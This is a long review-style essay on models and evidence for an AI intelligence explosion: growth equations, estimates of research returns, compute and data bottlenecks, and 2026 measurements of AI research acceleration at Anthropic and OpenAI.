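Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, includes money in a more detailed version. His research community consists of a fixed number of humans plus as many AI researchers as the budget can buy. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years while the community is at its original size, and the doubling time falls in proportion as the community grows. If each year's budget is enough, at the starting price, to match the whole human community, the model reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years.

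Spending less therefore delays the infinity but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues find the same when a developer diverts a constant share of its AI workforce to other work, such as safety research. To turn runaway growth into exponential growth, the share has to increase with capability. With their illustrative values, the share would have to be 47% when the AI is ten times as capable as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

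Solomonoff thought the equations would break down as the result approached infinity, probably because computing costs couldn't keep falling exponentially. "Infinity is a bit high", he wrote, but he considered growth of at least a hundredfold very likely in the 11-year case. He compared the effect to relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving in a single year.

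To see what a floor changes, suppose that no doubling in the simplified version can take less than a month. The waits are then 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months, followed by one month each time. Six doublings are complete at year 4, when the original version reaches infinity, so computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast. The table compares this with longer floors:

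| Shortest possible doubling | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | – | – |
| 1 month | 64 | 262,144 | 1.1 billion |
| 6 months | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 1 year | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Any of these floors rules out unlimited power in the literal sense, but the practical outcome depends far more on the floor's length than on its existence. With a floor of one month, computers are a billion times as fast by year 6, so their power may well be unlimited in the practical sense. With a floor of one year, they are 32 times as fast after six years, compared with 8 times if the doubling time had never changed, which is a large acceleration but hardly unlimited power.

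These floors limit the rate of growth only because each round brings exactly one doubling. If later rounds brought larger gains, growth could keep accelerating even if the rounds stayed the same length. For example, if four six-month rounds multiplied capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the total increase after two years would be almost 33,000-fold. In the last round, capability would double about every three weeks, even though the round still took six months. This is why Ord asks researchers to track generation time separately from doubling time.

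Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the economists' equation. They add a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research, and show that any delay removes the singularity. Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and their illustrative values, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, an AI would go from a thousand times its starting capability to roughly a million times in about half a year, and to a trillion times in another half-year.

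Their proof assumes a delay before each improvement helps with research, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements help immediately. Some loops in AI development are very short. For example, an agent can take just seconds to rewrite its *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Ord thinks such loops will soon run out of useful changes if the model stays the same. Better training methods take months to help with research, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. AI could shorten all of these loops, but it seems very unlikely that it could make them arbitrarily short.

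### What the curve measures

So far A has represented capability as a number, but there is no agreed scale for capability, and the shape of progress depends on the scale, as it did with the chess ratings of Deep Blue and Rybka. On the standard Elo scale, a 400-point lead means that the odds of winning are 10 to 1. A program that gains 100 points every year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year.

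Both descriptions are correct, so whether AI progress is accelerating may depend on the scale chosen. Ord shows that whether there is a singularity depends less on the scale. Changing from odds to Elo could turn exponential growth into linear growth, but if A goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too.

The situation is different when one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. If an AI has a constant 1% chance of ruining a task for every hour of human work the task represents, its time horizon is about 69 hours. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the horizon rises to about 693 hours, and if it falls to zero, the horizon is infinite.

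An infinite time horizon would mean that the AI had reduced a small risk of failure to zero and was perfectly reliable at the kind of task in the test. That would be impressive, but it wouldn't be infinite intelligence. Ord notes that the AI might still be bad at learning from experience or at creative work. Another system might also solve much harder problems with less computing power.

The models based on efficiency have a related weakness, since they describe only a growing number of AI researchers, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He considers this a kind of lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful. But much recent progress in AI comes from training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, so even unlimited computing power might not help much with other tasks.

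Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that such models assume enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each chip. If AI only gets more work out of each chip, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If it only becomes able to do more tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread across them. The slower of the two improvements determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

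In Tadepalli's model, the conditions for sustained acceleration and for a singularity are the same because the feedback is continuous and follows power laws. A minimum generation time would remove the singularity, but the model's point about the slower of the two would still matter.

### From acceleration to plateau

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. At first, human research makes capability grow exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again if each round still improves capability by the same percentage, but at a much higher rate than before. Finally, improvements become harder to make and capability levels off.

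The standard equation for growth that levels off is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. When A is small compared with K, the second term hardly matters and growth looks exponential. Growth starts to slow when A reaches half the ceiling, and it stops as A approaches K. If capability doubled every month in the fast phase and the ceiling were a million times the starting level, the whole phase would last about two years. Someone living through it might see growth that looked unlimited until near the end.

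The ceiling might be the most that any reasoner could do with the available matter and energy, but it could also be much lower. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits well below the best possible hardware and algorithms. Some skills may need training data that nobody has. Systems might also become too complex to improve, like the unmanageably large brains that Good considered in 1962. So an intelligence explosion might stop before it produced a perfect reasoner, and two explosions with different starting points might end at different levels.

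In the economists' equation, ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, which slows growth but never stops it. The modeller therefore has to add this kind of ceiling separately, along with any floor on generation time. The modeller can then calculate what follows from these limits, but the equations give no reason to choose one value over another.

The early part of the curve may not settle the matter either. Suppose a company's AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. After a year it is about 310 times as capable. This growth is faster than exponential, but even if the pattern continued forever, it would never reach infinity. A finite stretch of data also can't show whether growth will speed up or slow down later. Ord still treats accelerating returns as limited evidence for an explosion.

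Measurement errors make this harder near the threshold. In the first table, growth with p = 1.01 reaches about 1,280 times the starting level after ten years, while exponential growth reaches 1,024 times. A slightly wrong estimate of the initial growth rate could easily hide the difference.

Li and colleagues calculate how much warning an observer might get. In their model, improvements arrive at random, at a rate that increases with capability, and take effect immediately. An ideal observer, who sees every improvement, knows the initial rate and accepts a 5% chance of error, has to distinguish runaway growth from steady exponential growth. The explosion takes about 17 to 19 months on average. If each improvement adds 1% to capability, the observer can recognise runaway growth after 130 improvements, with about ten months left. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine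 improvements, and less than two months remain.

Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Real observers would probably do worse with the same data, since they see papers and new models but not every improvement as it happens. However, they could use other evidence. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the later stage when it practises on problems with checkable answers.

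## Estimates from historical data: diminishing returns and the need for compute

The equations don't give values for their most important numbers, above all r, which compares the benefit of additional research effort with the rate at which further improvements get harder to find. Economists have estimated r for many technologies, and a few researchers have recently done the same for AI software. Most of the central estimates for AI are a little above 1, the threshold above which fully automated research would accelerate, but most of their uncertainty ranges extend below 1. The estimates also largely leave out the chips that AI researchers need for experiments, and including them could reverse the result.

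### Getting r from historical data

In the economists' equation for the growth of ideas, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β) × E^λ, where E is now the amount of research labour. If A and E have both grown at steady rates, this product must have stayed constant, and r is the number of times A doubled each time E doubled.

For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014, or about once every two years. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is about four doublings, so r was around 5. Thorstad cites this eighteenfold increase against an intelligence explosion. The figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who found the same pattern in agriculture and drug development.

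The rising effort shows only that β is above zero. An explosion requires β to be below λ, and in the chip industry it was apparently far below. Bloom and colleagues measured spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, so the figure for labour alone would be lower. For the US economy as a whole, their estimates imply an r of only about 0.3. Because r differs so widely between fields, AI software needs its own estimate.

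### Estimates for AI software

In 2025 Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, and the economist Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI. They used publication records as a stand-in for research effort and compared the growth in effort with the rate at which software improved. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 90% intervals are wide:

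- 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision
- 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error
- 1.07 to 3.21 for language models

Two of the three estimates include values at which progress would fade. Other estimates are similar. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also compared software progress in several fields with the growing number of researchers, and gives a range of 1 to 4. An estimate for computer chess, where ratings provide unusually good data, is 0.83.

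Tadepalli got 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of AI software efficiency, which has risen about 2.5-fold a year, by that of the staff of leading AI companies, which has risen about 2.4-fold. When he varied all the inputs of his model within plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. The share was zero among the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the ranges reflect only what researchers have published.

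Efficiency growth is also the number researchers disagree about most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates that include a threefold gain per year for initial training and a tenfold gain for the whole process of building a model. For small training runs, one estimate is only 1.5-fold. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, these three rates would give an r of about 1.3, 2.7 and 0.5, so the choice of estimate can change whether the calculation predicts that AI progress explodes or fizzles.

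### From r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues work out what r might mean in practice. Their group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two people who wrote the Forethought report. They average the results for the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Once AI does all the research, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), here A^0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

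For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the compute needed for training. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But if the series continues forever, its sum is only slightly larger:

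4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

In the model, software is 512 times as efficient after 17 months and infinitely efficient less than two months later. Infinite efficiency is impossible, and the model probably stops being realistic much earlier. Its fourth doubling takes just under two months, while a large training run can take three months or more. Ord showed how much depends on this generation time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation breaks down in the limit, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They also point out that economists have tested it on growth of a few per cent a year.

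The average λ also looks doubtful. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but because some work is duplicated, it should be less than twice as fast. If we set λ to 1 and keep the same r, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, which is still very fast. The result depends much more on r. At λ = 0.7 and β = 1, for example, each doubling would take 23% longer than the last.

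### Why the true value could be higher or lower

The most serious reason to expect a lower r is that the historical data come from years when companies were also buying far more compute. Some software improvements help much only in large training runs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute and relatively small ones at low compute. If some of the apparent software progress came from having more chips, progress would be slower in a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips hardly grows.

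Other considerations suggest a higher r. Most estimates count only improvements in a model's initial training. They leave out gains from later training, in which the model practises tasks, and from better tools for using it. Chan and colleagues also assume that a model trained with twice the efficiency is worth twice as many researchers, which they call "potentially questionable". If Tadepalli is right that weak researchers can't replace a brilliant one, better models could contribute more than the equation allows.

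Other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Language models have benefited from ideas in computer vision, for instance, so a count of language researchers misses some of the relevant effort. The estimate of r is then too low if vision research grew more slowly than language research, and too high if it grew faster. Whatever r is now, Chan and colleagues expect it to fall below 1 eventually as software approaches the limits of what is possible.

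### The need for compute

The workforce in these models could become enormous very quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used around 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models, the company could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the uncertainty range is 2 million to 200 million.

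These researchers would also need chips for their experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might be waiting for results.

Economists describe this with a production function in which two inputs can partly replace each other. If E is research labour and K is compute for experiments, and both matter equally at the start, research output is

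F = (½K^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

We can set K and E to 1 today, so F is also 1. The lower ρ is, the harder it is to replace compute with labour. Suppose ρ = −0.2 and the number of researchers grows without limit. E^(−0.2) then shrinks to zero, the second term disappears, and we get

F = (½)^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32

Even an infinite number of researchers would make research only about 30 times as fast. The table shows how much the ceiling depends on ρ:

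| ρ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Tadepalli reports that models of AI and economic growth typically use values equivalent to a ρ between −1 and −0.5. Those values would limit the speed-up to between twofold and fourfold. But they are based on how easily machines replace workers across whole economies. AI research may be quite different, because a clever researcher can often learn the same thing from a smaller experiment.

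A 30-fold speed-up would fit a year of progress into less than two weeks, at least until the problems got harder. But it would be a one-off jump rather than a self-sustaining acceleration. With equal shares, 1% more researchers initially adds only 0.5% to research output, so r would have to be above 2 for progress to keep accelerating. With ten times as many researchers and ρ = −0.2, r would have to be above 2.6. Limited compute can therefore prevent an explosion long before research nears the ceiling.

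The requirement may be even stricter, because one estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's share of research is one third and ρ is zero, the loop accelerates only if r is above 3. All three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would then be too low, although the top of the range for language models is just above 3.

### What the companies' spending shows

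*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how easily labour replaces compute. It uses data on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the two inputs are easy to exchange, companies should shift strongly towards compute as it gets cheaper relative to wages. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures the size of this shift. It equals 1/(1−ρ), so ρ = −0.2 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.83, and any σ below 1 implies a ceiling.

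Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. The first treats all compute alike. Compute became much cheaper over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute can easily replace each other, so an explosion requires only that r is above 1.

The second version counts only experiments close in size to the largest current models, assuming that researchers learn too little from small experiments about what works at full scale. The largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies kept paying for them. In this version σ is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing. An explosion would be possible only if ideas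 got easier to find, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could produce one too. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

The data aren't good enough to choose between the two results. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much compute went to research. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that it was always one third of the amount used for training. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year suggests that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. A different constant ratio wouldn't affect the results, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. The second is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio means that the companies could always run the same number of full-scale experiments.

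Supporters of the explosion hypothesis reply that AI researchers would find ways to use less compute. Chan and colleagues suggest that these researchers could predict large-scale results from smaller experiments, make experiments more efficient, choose methods that need less compute, or find improvements without running experiments at all. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, so this is plausible. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time gain isn't enough. If experiments at a thousandth of full size were always sufficient, companies could run a thousand times as many, but compute would still limit progress. The predictions would have to keep improving for as long as the explosion lasted.

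Forethought's own estimate of the size of an explosion is finite. In a follow-up report, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used a central r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but gave only about a 20% chance to more than ten years in one. Either would change society hugely, but neither is close to unlimited intelligence unless a few years of progress are enough to reach it.

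### Running short of data

Data could also limit the loop. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Training on problems with checkable answers reduces the need for human-written data, especially in AI research.

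Researchers disagree about how much data matters for software progress. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. Some of those gains, such as those from filtering out low-quality text, may be available only once, but AI could take over other data work, such as designing new practice problems. In an earlier study, Ho and colleagues concluded that most improvements in algorithms help models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious.

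Cunningham and colleagues point out that if AI improves mainly where answers are easy to check, narrow skills such as optimising code could improve explosively, while the broad skills that the rest of the economy depends on improve much more slowly. But they think a narrow system might also discover methods that let AI learn other things more easily.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

The estimates of r describe what would happen after full automation. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam (2026) considers how strong the loop is now, and writes that it would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". He still expects very rapid progress and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

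His main arguments, as summarised by the economics writer Noah Smith in Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, are:

- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Diminishing returns mean that each increase in capability speeds up research by less.
- Faster progress requires exponentially more compute and money.
- There is no sign yet that AI progress is accelerating.

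Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate is less pessimistic than his. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. For the loop to sustain itself, a one-point gain has to speed up research enough to produce another one-point gain.

Software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so 15% more effort should eventually yield about 15% more efficiency. That would raise the ECI by roughly one point (0.15 × 6.5, where 6.5 is the index's historical response to compute). The threshold is therefore a 15% increase in research effort per ECI point.

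To estimate the actual figure, the economists used Anthropic engineers' reports that AI had made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence of a speed-up. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and more cautious assumptions give results close to Naam's range. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would make the loop 3.6 to 7.3 times too weak. If we instead accept the fourfold gain but apply it only to labour, which makes up a third of research costs, the loop is about five times too weak.

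But the loop could be getting stronger even if an average over 16 points doesn't show it. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would average 19% per point, which is already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues see plenty of evidence that the return has been rising. In METR (2026), a note on the paper, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam's figure seems a reasonable estimate of the average so far, but it is weak evidence about the next generation of models.

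His fourth argument has a similar problem. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show that a loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. In the same model, progress can also be very fast without self-amplification, for example because human researchers are productive, so a burst of rapid progress wouldn't prove Naam wrong either. The factual claim is also in dispute, since METR found in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had accelerated.

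The argument about money has more support. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, this makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Adding chips and money to the loop

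The analysis so far assumes that AI doesn't expand or improve the supply of chips. Over a longer period, AI could also help design better chips and build the factories that make them. *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that these feedback loops could produce an intelligence explosion even if software alone didn't. They would start more slowly but might eventually become very fast. The paper estimates that effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency, could grow by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching physical limits.

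Two feedback loops that are each too weak to raise growth rates alone can do so together. Suppose that doubling the quality of software makes software progress 1.6 times as fast. The growth rate of software then falls, because progress would have to double along with quality to keep that rate constant. Suppose the same is true of hardware, and that doubling either one also makes progress in the other 1.3 times as fast. If both double, progress in each becomes about 2.1 times as fast (1.6 × 1.3), so both growth rates rise.

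Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) develop the general theory of such combinations in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They list how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other input and calculate a single number for the whole network, its dominant eigenvalue. Growth accelerates if this number is above 1, and in the example it is 1.1.

The results depend heavily on how well AI can make up for tasks that only people can do. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that automating more than just 13% of tasks leads to explosive growth. This assumes that the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck. If they do, adding more AI workers helps less and less, and growth slows unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough to compensate. Davidson and colleagues find that sufficiently fast automation of both software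 and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation longest.

Better AI also brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly operating inside AI companies already. It may weaken if companies run short of electricity or capital, or if people oppose data centres near their homes. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

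## Measurements inside AI companies, and what experts expect

Researchers can now use data from inside AI companies to test Naam's claim that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. The best evidence against it comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A small team from METR spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

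### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on interviews with about fifteen employees and internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier pace, the past year's progress would have taken roughly two years.

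That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR estimates "around twice" the old rate on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The tests are also getting too easy for the best models, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

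The shape of the curve is uncertain too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concedes that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, with no change in the trend. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos also fits quite well if the trend becomes 1.63 times as steep. On that reading, progress accelerated, but by less than METR's headline figure.

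Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement about why progress sped up, which is the question that matters most here.

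Anthropic also had a financial interest in the answer. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) points out that the company was about to sell shares to the public and would benefit from appearing to accelerate. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's earlier statements erred toward understating the speedup. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed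 the company's early-warning threshold.

### More compute, new methods or AI labour?

Faster progress is evidence for the self-improvement loop only if AI is causing the speedup. Progress could also speed up because a company is adding compute more quickly than before, or because it may have found a training method that brings large gains for a year or two.

METR could check the first possibility because it saw how much compute Anthropic used for training. Compute grew throughout, but the earlier trend already reflected steady growth, so only faster growth could explain an acceleration. METR is confident that compute growth doesn't explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats this as one of the firmer findings.

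New methods are harder to separate from AI labour, especially when AI helps to develop them. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It tentatively guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7.

AI models could also be improving faster because of work by outside experts, which is easy to miss in a company's staffing figures. AI developers buy thousands of practice environments, in which these experts set up a realistic job, such as analysing a company takeover, and write rules for marking the results. invertedpassion puts the industry that makes this training data at $10 billion. People do much of the work, so a developer that buys more of it could improve its models faster without any help from AI. But AI agents are also starting to speed up this work, so this explanation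 also partly involves AI helping to improve AI.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, calculates how much AI would have to help in order to double the pace. Her argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) starts from the fact that overall progress comes from both compute and better software. If compute used to supply a share s of progress and its growth hasn't changed, then

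overall pace = s + (1 − s) × software pace

For the overall pace to double, software must improve 2.5 times as fast if s is a third, and three times as fast if s is a half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in software research. With no extra compute for experiments, labour must increase by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about 10. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

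*My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from earlier in 2026, put the speed-up in engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6. Even if that applied to all research labour, Cotra's model would make overall progress only 13% to 18% faster. A fourfold speed-up, which Anthropic engineers had reported earlier, would make it 50% to 67% faster. So either AI became far more useful within a few months, or the model overestimates the labour speed-up needed for a given gain in overall progress. The second is possible, because a smaller speed-up would be enough if labour matters more than experiments.

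Staff estimates can't settle this. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. AI tools are far better now, but that doesn't make people better at estimating their own speed.

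A randomised trial would separate AI's effect from the other causes by comparing research teams that worked with AI to similar teams that worked without it, but a company racing its competitors is unlikely to take AI away from half of its researchers.

### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the company's figure that by May 2026 Claude had written 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's software. The company says full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without people, hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable.

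When researchers produce eight times as much code, their research output may grow by much less. Thomas Kwa of METR tried several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if coding and other work contribute equally and only coding grows eightfold, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. But Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of it were padding, output would only double. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

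OpenAI reports more directly on what its agents can do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". According to the company, the intern can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

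The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), shows how uneven these abilities are. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

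To see how such success rates might affect speed, suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to do the task from scratch if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, using the agent makes the work only 7% faster on average. At 46% it is 42% faster, and at 79% it is 2.7 times as fast. But a project that needs equal numbers of the tasks with 79% and 25% success would be only about 1.5 times as fast, because people would still do most of the harder half.

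A researcher can do something else while several agents work. OpenAI ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, but that figure counts running time, including time the agents spent on failed attempts. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against reading the figure as a threefold speed-up. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

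### Tests of public models

Public models provide evidence that outsiders can check. METR measures their time horizons by giving them tasks with known human completion times and fitting a curve to their successes and failures. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that its original data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the doubling time to about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

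If that pace continued, it would take about 22 months for AI to reach tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours), but it wouldn't necessarily be able to replace that person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows the code may need much less time. Most of the tasks involve programming or machine learning and have clear success criteria. Agents do worse when the work is messier or when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

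Long tasks are also hard to calibrate. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. By May the best models were so close to the top of the range that METR called any result above 16 hours unreliable, which is why the harder tasks were needed.

METR also tested skills that researchers need but computers can't easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful experiment is much closer to a senior researcher's work than fixing a program is, so these failures matter more for self-improvement than their small number suggests. If AI can't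 choose promising directions, people will still limit the pace of research, however quickly AI writes code.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests for acceleration more formally. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four capability measures. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted later results, then added another observation and repeated the test. This protects against choosing a curve that matches the past closely but forecasts badly.

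Three of the four measures had accelerated: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests. The best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. There was no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

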